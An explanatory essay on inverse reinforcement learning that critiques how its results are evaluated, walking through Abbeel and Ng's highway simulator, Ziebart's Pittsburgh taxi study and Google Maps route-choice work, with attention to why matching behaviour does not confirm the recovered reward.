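# Judging inverse reinforcement learning by how well it imitates rather than by the reward it recovers

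## What does inverse reinforcement learning produce, and what can be tested?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer, from a record of someone's behaviour, the goals that would explain it. The goals take the form of a reward function, a rule that scores how good each situation is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng first treated it formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Engineers have since applied IRL to robots and cars, and the papers that made it well known mostly checked whether the machine behaved like the person it learned from. That check does not establish that the inferred reward is right, because a machine can drive like its teacher while optimising a different reward from the teacher's.

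### The vocabulary, on a highway

A convenient example is the small driving simulator in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The car travels along a three-lane highway at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, so slower cars keep appearing ahead. The driver has five actions: steer to the left, middle or right lane, or drive off the road on either side. The simulation runs at ten steps a second.

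The state is the situation at one moment, here the car's lane and the positions of the cars around it. The dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. Here they describe how quickly the car changes lanes when the driver steers and what the traffic does in the meantime. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. The reward is a number for each step, low for a collision and perhaps a little higher in the right lane than in the left.

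Adding up those numbers over a drive gives the return, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as a discounted sum. Written out term by term, it is

$$G(\pi) = \text{average of } \left( r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1} \right)$$

Here π is the policy, T is the number of steps, and each r is the reward for one step, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state. The average is taken over all random outcomes. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision ten seconds from now counts about 37% as much as a collision now.

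Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the policy with the highest return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with recorded behaviour, usually along with the dynamics, and looks for a reward that the behaviour would roughly maximise. The literature calls whoever supplied the behaviour the expert, even when the behaviour is bad, as with one of Abbeel and Ng's experts, who was trying to hit as many cars as possible.

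To keep the search manageable, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. They used fifteen features to describe which of the five road positions the car was in and how far away the nearest car in its lane was, so finding the reward meant finding fifteen weights.

Behavioural cloning can also copy a driver, but it uses no reward. It treats each recorded moment as a training example and fits a direct mapping from the state to the driver's action. *Inverse RL and Reward Learning*, Brown's course slides, distinguishes predicting what the human would do from inferring the human's reward. Cloning does only the first, and it has trouble in states the expert rarely visited because it has few examples there. Abbeel and Ng point out that replaying the expert's exact path works even less well on a highway, because the traffic is different every time.

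### Two products

Casas, in *CSC2626 Imitation Learning for Robotics*, describes IRL as recovering a reward from demonstrations, then using reinforcement learning to find the corresponding policy. The method therefore produces both a reward and a policy. From two minutes of careful driving, Abbeel and Ng's program returned a set of reward weights, including −0.077 for a collision and +0.032 for being in the right lane, and a policy that could steer the simulated car. A researcher could examine the weights and the car's driving separately.

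Many algorithms produce a policy along with the reward. They guess a reward, solve for its policy, compare that policy with the expert's behaviour, adjust the guess and repeat. The resulting policy is much easier to show to an audience than fifteen reward weights.

Which output matters depends on what the user wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, points out that when the aim is imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones, as long as they help with imitation. They do need to be the real ones when the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants.

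### Why anyone wants the reward

One practical reason to learn a reward from demonstrations is that rewards can be hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but still could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. A driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, pedestrians and the kerb, and nobody knows how much weight each should get. Abbeel and Ng add in a footnote that the "true" reward might be something like personal happiness, which doesn't help in programming a car. Engineers in this position tend to adjust a hand-written reward until the behaviour looks right, and learning the reward from a demonstration would spare them that work.

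The other reason is Ng and Russell's claim, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that the reward and not the policy is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the highway example, the reward's fifteen weights are shorter than a rule covering every arrangement of traffic. If the car is loaded with bricks and takes twice as long to change lanes, the old policy will begin its manoeuvres too late. Collisions are still very bad, so a planner that accounts for the bricks can use the same reward to work out a new policy.

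This argument is reasonable, but Abbeel and Ng, who adopted the claim, called it a presupposition of reinforcement learning, and course slides from McGill University (2024) still list it as one. The argument is also about the correct reward. It does not establish that the reward an algorithm returns will be equally robust and transferable, which needs to be tested.

### Zero everywhere

Ng and Russell knew that there was a difficulty, and their own mathematics makes it plain. Suppose the expert always takes action a₁ (relabel the actions in each state so that this holds). Write P with the subscript a₁ for the table of transition probabilities under the expert's action, P with the subscript a for the same table under some alternative, and R for the list of rewards, one per state. The Gradient gives their result: the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action a,

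$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Multiplying the inverse by R gives the return from each state for a driver who follows the expert's policy. The whole line then means that taking a different action for one step never leads, on average, to states with higher returns.

If every entry of R is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds for any policy. The same is true of any constant reward. If a crash is worth as much as a clean run, a careful driver and one who aims at other cars are both behaving optimally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace this observation to Russell's 1998 paper and stress that the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more demonstrations will not remove it.

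Ng and Russell added preferences of their own to choose among the rewards that satisfy the inequality. Their method favours a reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards, which pushes most entries to zero. These are sensible tie-breakers, but they come from the designer, and the driver has given no evidence that their real goals are sparse.

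Later researchers have tried other solutions. The maximum-entropy methods that Gleave and Toyer describe model the expert as maximising return plus a bonus for acting randomly, so mistakes are improbable but not impossible. This rules out a constant reward in the highway example, because with a constant reward, an expert of this kind would choose evenly among the five actions, and no careful driver does that. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the constant-reward example has misled people into thinking that no model is ever identifiable. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli instead describe estimating the whole set of compatible rewards and putting off choosing one.

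Ruling out the all-zero reward still leaves many candidate reward functions. Gleave and Toyer note that some differences between them are harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. Other differences do change the best policy, though perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

The field began by judging the recovered reward itself, on toy problems where the true reward was already known. In one of Ng and Russell's experiments, an agent walks from one corner of a five-by-five grid to the opposite one, and 30% of its moves go in a random direction. The method was given the policy and the dynamics and had to recover the reward. Ng and Russell had written that reward themselves, so they could compare it with the recovered version. Shaz-5 reports a close match on the grid in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, an informal re-run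 posted on GitHub.

### Five kinds of test

Researchers have five main ways to check the output of an IRL method, and they differ a good deal in what they can detect.

| Test | What it needs | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the expert in the training environment | The demonstrations, and the same road and car to run the learned policy on | The policy |
| Prediction of held-out trajectories | Demonstrations kept out of training | The policy, used as a forecast |
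| New-task test | New starts, goals or maps for the same car, and a standard of success there | The reward in part, if a planner optimises it afresh; otherwise the policy |
| Changed-dynamics test | An altered car or altered physics, fresh optimisation, and a standard of success | The reward |
| Comparison with a known true reward | A task whose reward the experimenter wrote | Either product, depending on what the experimenter compares |

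Suppose the expert drives in the right lane for two minutes while the slower cars all happen to keep to the middle and left lanes. A "careful" candidate reward has a heavy penalty for collisions and a small bonus for being in the right lane. A "lane-keeping" candidate has only the bonus.

Checking whether the car matches the expert on this road cannot distinguish the two rewards. Both produce a car that stays in the right lane and hits nobody, so they look the same whether the researcher judges by eye or compares totals such as time spent in each lane. Behavioural cloning, which learns no reward, could also pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a reward is correct, although failing would show that something had gone wrong.

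Testing on held-out trajectories checks for a different fault, memorising the training drives. The researcher trains the model on some of the expert's trips and measures how well it predicts the rest. This can also expose the error in the lane-keeping reward if, on a held-out trip, the expert swerves around a slow car in the right lane. The test will miss the error if all the trips came from the same quiet afternoon, because the held-out trips will look much like the training ones.

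A new-task test can create that encounter deliberately by putting a slow car in the right lane and having a planner optimise each reward from scratch. The planner steers around the car under the careful reward but hits it under the lane-keeping reward. The planning has to be redone because running the old policy on the new road would test how well that policy generalises, not the reward.

This test will also miss some errors. For example, a recovered reward might be highest when the driver starts each lane change exactly forty metres behind a slower car. Forty metres is a good distance for this particular car, so the reward gives good driving on any map, but it encodes a fact about the car's steering as a goal. If the car is loaded with bricks and needs eighty metres, optimising the same reward produces a crash. This changed-dynamics test comes closest to checking whether a reward is transferable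 in the sense that the brick example needed. It takes more work, because someone has to define good driving in the heavier car, either by demonstrating it or by agreeing on a measure such as collisions. The change also has to be large enough to matter. If the old policy still drives well with the bricks, success with the reward proves very little.

An experimenter who knows the true reward can use it in two tests that are easy to confuse. The first compares the recovered reward with the true one, as Ng and Russell did on their grid. Skalse warns that two rewards can be numerically close yet very different in what matters, or far apart yet equivalent, so this comparison takes some care. The second test uses the true reward only to score the learned policy, so its result concerns the policy and not the recovered reward. Abbeel and Ng did this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where they reported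 the learned policy's performance under the true reward as a fraction of the expert's.

Evaluators sometimes acknowledge that they score imitation because the data cannot identify the reward. *Gridworld navigation*, part of the documentation for the software package econirl, scores methods on a simulated grid by the distance between policies. The stated reason is that data from this grid cannot identify the reward parameters separately. For one maximum-entropy method, two of the three reward directions are unidentified.

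Either form of the comparison needs a task whose reward someone has written down, which mostly means using simulated experts. Abbeel and Ng said they could not report results under a true reward for the five driving styles in their simulator, because no such reward existed. The difficulty of writing one by hand was also their reason for using IRL.

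## What did the first apprenticeship-learning result guarantee?

Abbeel and Ng proved that their program would perform about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward. The program never sees that reward, and they acknowledged that it may never recover it. The guarantee holds because the program matches the expert on a short list of totals, which determine performance under every reward of the kind they allowed.

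### The bound

Abbeel and Ng give every state s a list of k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1. In symbols, the weighted sum that they assume for the true reward is w\*·φ(s). The sizes of the true weights sum to at most 1, so the reward always lies between −1 and 1. The feature expectations of a policy are its average discounted feature totals:

$$\mu(\pi) = \text{average of } \left( \phi(s_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \dots \right)$$

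This gives one number per feature. With γ at 0.99, a driver who never leaves the right lane has a total of 100 for the "right lane" feature.

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, applying the weights at every step gives the same return as adding up the features first and applying the weights at the end. The return of a policy is therefore w\*·μ(π). Two drivers with the same k feature totals get the same return, whatever the weights are.

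A learner working from recorded data will only match the totals approximately. Write μ with the subscript E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that the learner's policy π̃ comes within a distance ε of them. Then

$$|G(\tilde\pi) - G(\pi_E)| = |w^* \cdot (\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le 1 \cdot \epsilon$$

The double bars denote straight-line (Euclidean) length. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results gives at most the product of the lists' lengths. The second inequality holds because a list of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 has length at most 1.

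The guarantee depends on the true weights only through their length, which the assumptions already cap. It therefore holds for every other set of weights under the cap, including sets that contradict each other. The guarantee does not use the learner's own guess at the reward, so that guess can be wrong without affecting it. Gleave and Toyer give the same argument for an exact match, then use maximum entropy to choose among the rewards that remain.

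Because the weights are capped, the bound can hold even when the learner does much worse than the expert. Suppose the expert spends 60% of the time in the right lane and never crashes, and the learner drives the same way but is in a collision for one time step in every ten thousand. If the true reward is 1 for the right lane and −10,000 for a collision, the expert averages 0.6 per step and the learner averages −0.4. To fit under the cap, both weights have to shrink by a factor of about ten thousand, which reduces the gap between the two drivers to about 0.0001 per step. That gap is still larger than the expert's average reward, which shrinks to about 0.00006.

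Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, make this objection in general form. They call the scaling of the features a hidden assumption and show that with the wrong scaling, the learner's return as a fraction of the expert's can fall without limit. They also ran experiments on ten-by-ten grids, measuring error as the squared difference between the learned policy and the expert's. Applying a linear transformation to the features, which left the true reward expressible, raised the 2004 method's average error from 0.047 to 0.070. Adding noise to the features raised it to 0.247. Their own method, which adjusts a reward to fit the expert's actions directly, stayed below 0.02 throughout.

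Abbeel and Ng did address a different weakness, which is that the true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features. They state that performance then falls in proportion to the largest error in approximating the reward with such a sum. A designer could remove the problem by giving every state-action pair its own feature, though the list would be enormous.

The bound is also two-sided. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* points out that the learner will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". In their driving simulator, a deliberately bad driver had 2.23 collisions a second and left the road 8 times a second, and the 2004 algorithm reproduced both figures exactly. Paul Christiano describes it as direct imitation in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*.

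Syed and Schapire's alternative method, trained on demonstrations from the same bad driver, drove at medium speed without any collisions because they had specified in advance which features were good and which were bad. It could even drive sensibly without any expert demonstrations. Without the information about the features, the method goes back to mimicking the driver.

### The max-margin loop

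The bound reduces the problem to finding a policy with the right totals. Abbeel and Ng do that with a loop they call the max-margin method:

1. Pick a policy at random and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest possible margin, t.
3. If t is no bigger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, treat those weights as a reward and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it.
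5. Work out the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

In symbols, with j running over the policies already collected, step 2 computes

$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \; \min_{j} \; w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu^{(j)})$$

A support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses the same calculation to separate two groups of points. Here the expert is one group and the learner's attempts so far are the other.

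On the highway, the random policy might drive across all the lanes and hit cars. The first weights would then penalise collisions and favour the right lane. The best policy for those weights might never leave the right lane, but the expert is there only 60% of the time, so the next weights would have to favour it less. Each set of weights corrects the attempts before it. Abbeel and Ng call step 2 an inverse reinforcement learning step, but say that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

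The algorithm returns a collection of policies, each with its own reward. For any true weights under the cap, at least one of these policies does as well as the expert, less ε. Which one depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to choose. A person can look through the policies and pick an acceptable one. A small extension limits this search to k + 1 policies, or sixteen for the highway's fifteen features. Alternatively, the program can pick a policy at random at the start of each trip and follow it throughout, with the odds set to bring the average totals as close as possible to the expert's.

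The mixture satisfies the bound but can still behave unlike the expert. Suppose an expert spends 60% of every trip in the right lane and the rest in the middle lane. A mixture that stays in the right lane throughout 60% of its trips and in the middle lane throughout the others has about the same lane totals. It therefore gets about the same return under any reward built from lane features, but none of its trips looks like one of the expert's. The algorithm also doesn't supply a single reward for which this mixture is the best policy.

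Abbeel and Ng also describe a simpler version, the projection method, which makes the role of the weights clear. It sets them equal to the expert's feature expectations minus those of the learner's best mixture so far, so the "reward" is just the remaining difference between the two.

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, build a method on the same subtraction. They call the resulting vector a witness because it is the reward that most clearly separates the learner from the expert, and they use it to adjust the policy directly without training a reward model. Given one demonstration per task on ten simulated control tasks, their method beat its competitors by 16% on average normalised return. Matching features can therefore work very well for a researcher who doesn't want to keep the reward. They describe inverse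 reinforcement learning as the task of deriving behaviours from demonstrations.

Two theorems complete the proof. The first is that the loop always stops, after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The second concerns how much data it needs, since in practice the expert's totals are estimates from m recorded trajectories. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

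$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For 64 features, 95% confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports 1,624,056 demonstrations for its own task, at a loss threshold of 0.1, and calls such bounds highly impractical for deciding when a robot has seen enough. Syed and Schapire's later bound is tighter but still very loose. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it needed 23,146 demonstrations to match the guarantee that the paper's new method could give from one. The formula gives a sufficient amount of data, though, and an experiment can succeed with far less.

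### A grid with a known reward

The first experiment succeeded with far less than the guarantee required. Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 regions of 16 by 16, with one feature for each region. An agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its attempts failed and resulted in a random move. Each region had a 10% chance of carrying a positive reward of random size, and they discarded grids with fewer than two rewarding regions. The expert was a program that followed the optimal policy.

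They then varied the number of expert trajectories from one to 100,000 and measured the learner's return under the true reward as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over 20 grids. With only a few trajectories, the learner's return approached the expert's. They compared this with three methods that copy actions. One repeated the expert's action in each square the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, which was too crude to reach the expert's level with any amount of data. The inverse reinforcement learning method needed fewer trajectories when it was told which regions had rewards, though not how large the rewards were.

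This is a real result about policies, but it needs qualifying. The score belongs to the best policy in the collection, and only someone who knows the true reward can identify it. The method also had the grid's exact dynamics and an exact planner, while the methods that copied actions did no planning. Abbeel and Ng credit the advantage to "learning a compact representation of the reward function". That may be part of the reason, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of the reward from the benefit of knowing the grid's dynamics and having features that match its regions.

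The grid experiments were also the only ones in which the experimenters could have checked the reward itself. They had generated the 64 true weights for each grid, and the algorithm produced 64 weights of its own. The paper reports the policies' returns and the distance between feature expectations, but it doesn't compare the two sets of weights. The experimenters didn't need that comparison for what they had set out to prove.

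### Five styles of driving

In the highway simulator, one author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each style, and the experimenters then chose a policy by inspection.

The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all, then prefers the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane and off-road, in that order. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" stays in the right lane but goes off-road to avoid hitting cars there. "Right lane nasty" drives off-road on the right and comes back to hit cars in the right lane. The fifth driver stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars, so it crashes into any in its way.

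| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Right lane, expert | Right lane, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.4700 | 0.5759 | +0.2340 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.7058 | 0.7447 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.2908 | 0.2666 | +0.1079 |
| Middle lane | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | +0.0094 |

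Each of the expert's entries matches a whole number of samples out of 1,200 (718/1,200 rounds to 0.5983), so the entries appear to be undiscounted shares of time.

For the nice style, the learner closely matches the expert. It is in the right lane 60.4% of the time against the expert's 59.8%, and it almost never crashes. This match also illustrates the bound, because the learner would score close to the expert under very different rewards. Its reward per step would be within 0.006 of the expert's if the driver's only goal were to be in the right lane, within 0.042 if the only goal were to be in the left lane, and within 0.0001 if the only goal were to crash. Abbeel and Ng printed six of the fifteen features, and for any weights of length 1 on those six, the gap is at most about 0.051. The learner's good score therefore doesn't help identify which of these rewards the driver had.

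The learner copied the nasty style less closely. It spent 32.0% of the time in the middle lane, compared with the expert's 46.7%, and hit cars somewhat more often. Abbeel and Ng claim only that the algorithm could "qualitatively" mimic every style, which seems fair, and they posted videos so that others could judge.

Since the five styles had no true reward to score against, the evidence consists of the videos and the feature totals.

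The theorems add little to that evidence. With a single trajectory, fifteen features and 95% confidence, the data formula gives a tolerance about seven times larger than the largest possible difference in return. The data guarantee also applies only to the mixture, or to some unidentified policy in the collection. The experimenters picked one policy by eye, and although it may well be a good one, the proof doesn't cover their choice.

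### The weights

Abbeel and Ng printed the weights that had generated each chosen policy, but cautioned that their theory guarantees nothing about these weights. They added that the values "generally make intuitive sense". This impression from looking at a table is the paper's only support for the idea that the method had recovered what the drivers wanted.

Much of the table does fit it. All four drivers with a preference about collisions got a collision weight with the right sign. The nice driver's weights also favour the right lane and penalise leaving the road on either side.

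Other entries fit less well. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but their weights are nearly equal (0.0078 and 0.0077). The right-lane-nasty driver was supposed to stay off the road except when there was a car to hit, and it spent 71% of its time off the road, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight (0.0590) than being off the road (0.0564). The nine unprinted weights, which concern the distance to the nearest car, might explain this, but if they do, nobody can judge the six printed weights on their own.

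The most awkward case is the middle-lane driver, who was supposed to ignore other cars. The natural weight on collisions for this driver is zero, but the algorithm returned +0.0094, which would imply a slight preference for collisions if read as the driver's actual reward.

In the simulator the error makes no visible difference. The weight on the middle lane is 0.8126 and every alternative to it has a negative weight, so going anywhere else lowers the reward by at least 0.82 per step. The car's speed is fixed, so a driver who stays in the middle lane cannot avoid a slower car ahead. With the printed weights, the car would behave the same if the collision weight were zero or −0.0094. If the car had brakes, the driver could avoid hitting the car ahead without changing lanes, and the sign of that weight could matter.

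## How were driving papers validated?

The drivers in Abbeel and Ng's simulator came with a written description of what they were trying to do. Real drivers don't, and researchers can't directly observe the reward that a taxi driver is maximising. So researchers who applied IRL to real driving mostly tested whether a fitted reward predicted where people drove.

### A probability for every path

Much of the later driving work builds on the model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They developed it because many mixtures of policies have the same feature totals as the expert, and they argued that the 2004 feature-matching method had no principled way to choose among them.

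Their rule is to take the most spread-out distribution over paths that still matches the expert's average totals. Entropy is the measure of spread, which gives the method its name. Any narrower distribution would favour some paths for reasons that have nothing to do with the features. When actions have certain outcomes, as turning at a junction does, the rule leads to a simple formula:

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

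Here ζ is a path, f with the subscript ζ is the list of feature totals along that path, and θ is the list of reward weights. Z is the sum of the top line over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. (For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.)

Suppose three routes lead to the airport, with rewards of −10, −10 and −12. The first two routes each get a probability of 47% and the third gets 6%, because each one-unit drop in reward divides a route's probability by about 2.7.

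Fitting the weights means making the recorded trips as probable as possible. The slope of the log-probability is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta$$

where f̃ is the average of the feature totals over the recorded trips. If the real drivers make two hard left turns per trip and the model's drivers make three, the program raises the cost of a hard left and tries again. The slope reaches zero when the two sets of totals agree.

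At that point Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, but it still provides no evidence about the true reward. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the exact reward weights is an ill-posed problem.

The program adds up over all paths on the city map without listing them, since their number grows exponentially with their length. It works backwards from the destination, giving each road segment a number that sums up all the ways of finishing the trip from there. It calculates this number from those of the segments that come next. The share that comes through each exit is the probability of taking that exit. A forward pass then sends imaginary traffic out from the origin according to these probabilities and counts how much crosses each segment.

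Some earlier methods assigned probabilities turn by turn instead of path by path, so they could give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin with the same turn. A turn-by-turn model gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the other two, but gives different percentages for the return trip from B to A. The path-by-path model gives each route a third in both directions.

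### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They cut the records into about 13,000 trips and threw out roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips, fewer than 2,000, and tested it on the other 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments.

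They described each path by 22 totals. These were the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and in each lane-count category, and the number of turns of each kind (straight, left, right, hard left and hard right). Each destination makes a slightly different planning problem, but they assumed the same 22 weights apply to all of them.

For each test trip, the program received the origin and destination and predicted a route. One score was the share of the driver's actual route, by distance, that the predicted route matched. Another was the percentage of trips on which at least 90% of the distance matched.

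| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, no learning from drivers | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Turn-by-turn model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy model | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the maximum entropy model's lead over every other model is statistically significant, but it is not large. A program based only on the assumption that taxi drivers like to arrive quickly already predicts 72% of the distance correctly, and learning 22 weights adds about six percentage points. The maximum entropy model leads the next-best IRL model by about one point. On nearly half the trips, it predicts less than 90% of the distance correctly.

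This is partly a new-task test, because the destinations vary and the planner must compute a new route from the weights each time. But training and testing use the same roads, drivers and 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues write that their approach can generalise to new road networks, but they report results only for the Pittsburgh area.

The researchers also used the model with Bayes' theorem to guess which of five places in the city a half-finished trip was heading to. A destination becomes less probable if the path so far would be an inefficient way to get there, so a taxi driving west is probably not going to any of the eastern destinations. In their example, two western destinations remain, and the model distinguishes between them mostly by how often people go to each. This is a kind of inference about what a driver wants, but the researchers supplied the five possible answers.

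The paper presents the learned weights as bar charts of costs in seconds. Ziebart and colleagues set the scale by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles an hour, or about 55 seconds a mile, and they report an extra cost of 1.4 seconds for every road segment on the route. The study did not separately check, such as by asking the drivers, whether these costs match the delays they would accept. They might, and readers will naturally interpret the turn chart that way, as a measurement of how many seconds of delay a driver would accept to avoid a hard left, because the weights are given in seconds.

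The features also don't fully determine some of these numbers. Every road segment has one road type, one speed category and one lane category, so the miles on a trip add up to the same total under each heading. Adding 30 seconds a mile to every road type and subtracting 30 seconds a mile from every speed category leaves the cost of every possible trip unchanged, so no number of taxi trips could distinguish the two sets of weights. If the bars for road types show the road-type weights alone, the ratio between an interstate and a local road depends partly on how the fitting procedure happened to split the cost between the headings.

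This ambiguity doesn't make route predictions worse in Pittsburgh or anywhere else with the same features, but it matters to anyone who reads the chart as a list of what taxi drivers care about. Later papers have read fitted weights as preferences in this way.

### Parking in the demonstrator's style

In the same year, Abbeel and colleagues (2008) applied apprenticeship learning to a robotic car in *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*. Their planner's cost function had seven terms, and the program learned the trade-offs between them from a human driver's demonstrations. The driver demonstrated three driving styles, five times each. To test each style, the researchers had the program learn from four of the demonstrations and compared the result with the remaining one.

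With so little data, leaving out a drive for testing was a sensible precaution against memorising. But that drive used the same car and came from the same person driving in the same style. The researchers also constrained the weights, so they, not the driver, supplied some of the information in the final cost. Syed and Schapire had similarly specified in advance which features were good.

Kuderer and colleagues (2015) later fitted cost functions to the driving styles of real drivers and judged the functions by whether they reproduced those styles. This test is reasonable for a car that should drive the way its owner likes, but a carmaker who wanted to use the same cost function in a heavier car would need a different experiment.

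### Route choice at Google

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, repeated the taxi experiment on a worldwide road network, using a graph with about 200 million states. They split two weeks of users' trips by date into training and test sets, and used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation.

The main measure counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Another measure was overlap, calculated as the road segments the two routes share divided by all the segments in either.

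| Worldwide driving model | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.91% | 65.38% |
| Fastest route plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.83% | 69.07% |
| IRL model | 49.58% | 72.08% |

The hand-tuned baseline penalized features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.9% over it, which in absolute terms is nearly seven points of exact matches and three points of overlap. For two-wheelers, which they could test in only nine metropolitan areas, the relative gain was 24.1%. These are big improvements for a product that so many people use, and the hand-tuned baseline was strong.

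The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference to route matching. In the nine test areas, with a reward that was a weighted sum of features, the maximum entropy method matched 45.21% of car routes exactly, a Bayesian method matched 45.24%, and the new method matched 45.52%. The new method treats the driver as choosing probabilistically for the first few steps and then following the single best route. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, considering many paths nearby and approximating further off. The idea is interesting, but a difference of about 0.3 percentage points in route matching is weak evidence for a claim about how people think.

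Changing the form of the reward made a bigger difference. Giving every road segment its own adjustable parameter raised the new method's score from 45.52% to 49.26%, and adding a neural network raised it to 50.30%. The worldwide version of this reward has 360 million parameters.

Barnes and colleagues examined some of the largest rewards, positive or negative, that the program had learned for road segments. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The router therefore sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the gated road anyway, and the program learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the map's mistake. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although it had flexible posts across it, and the program learned a large negative reward there.

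Both corrections are useful, but neither is a good description of what anyone wants. Drivers in Nottingham don't especially like that stretch of road. The learned number compensates for an error in the map, much as the forty-metre reward in the lane-change example encoded a fact about the car's steering. If someone at Google corrected the gate on the map and left the learned number in place, the segment's reward would be too high, and the router could start sending people through it when they have a better route. A test on next week's trips with this week's map would count the correction as fully successful and couldn't reveal that problem.

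Barnes and colleagues used trips that people made in active navigation mode, with a suggested route on the screen. Some drivers were presumably just following it. To that extent, the demonstrations reflect the old router's suggestions as well as the travellers' preferences, so predicting them well is not quite the same as knowing which roads people like. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge more broadly that the program will inadvertently learn some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences.

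They also tested how well a reward learned in one city works in another, which Ziebart and colleagues had not done. They trained a reward in each of five cities (Barcelona, Enschede, Nottingham, Strasbourg and Syracuse) and evaluated it in the other four. In 18 of the 20 combinations, accuracy was lower than with a model trained in the test city. The average drop was about 2.5%, and the largest was 9.1%, for a reward trained in Barcelona and used in Syracuse. The two exceptions were the rewards from Nottingham and Strasbourg, which did very slightly better in Barcelona than Barcelona's own.

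Barnes and colleagues take the drops as a sign of local preferences, and drivers in upstate New York may well care about different things from drivers in Barcelona. But a reward fitted to some quirk of Barcelona's streets or map data would also do worse in Syracuse, even if drivers in both places wanted the same things. The test can't separate the two explanations. It also can't be used on rewards with one number per road segment, because those numbers belong to particular roads.

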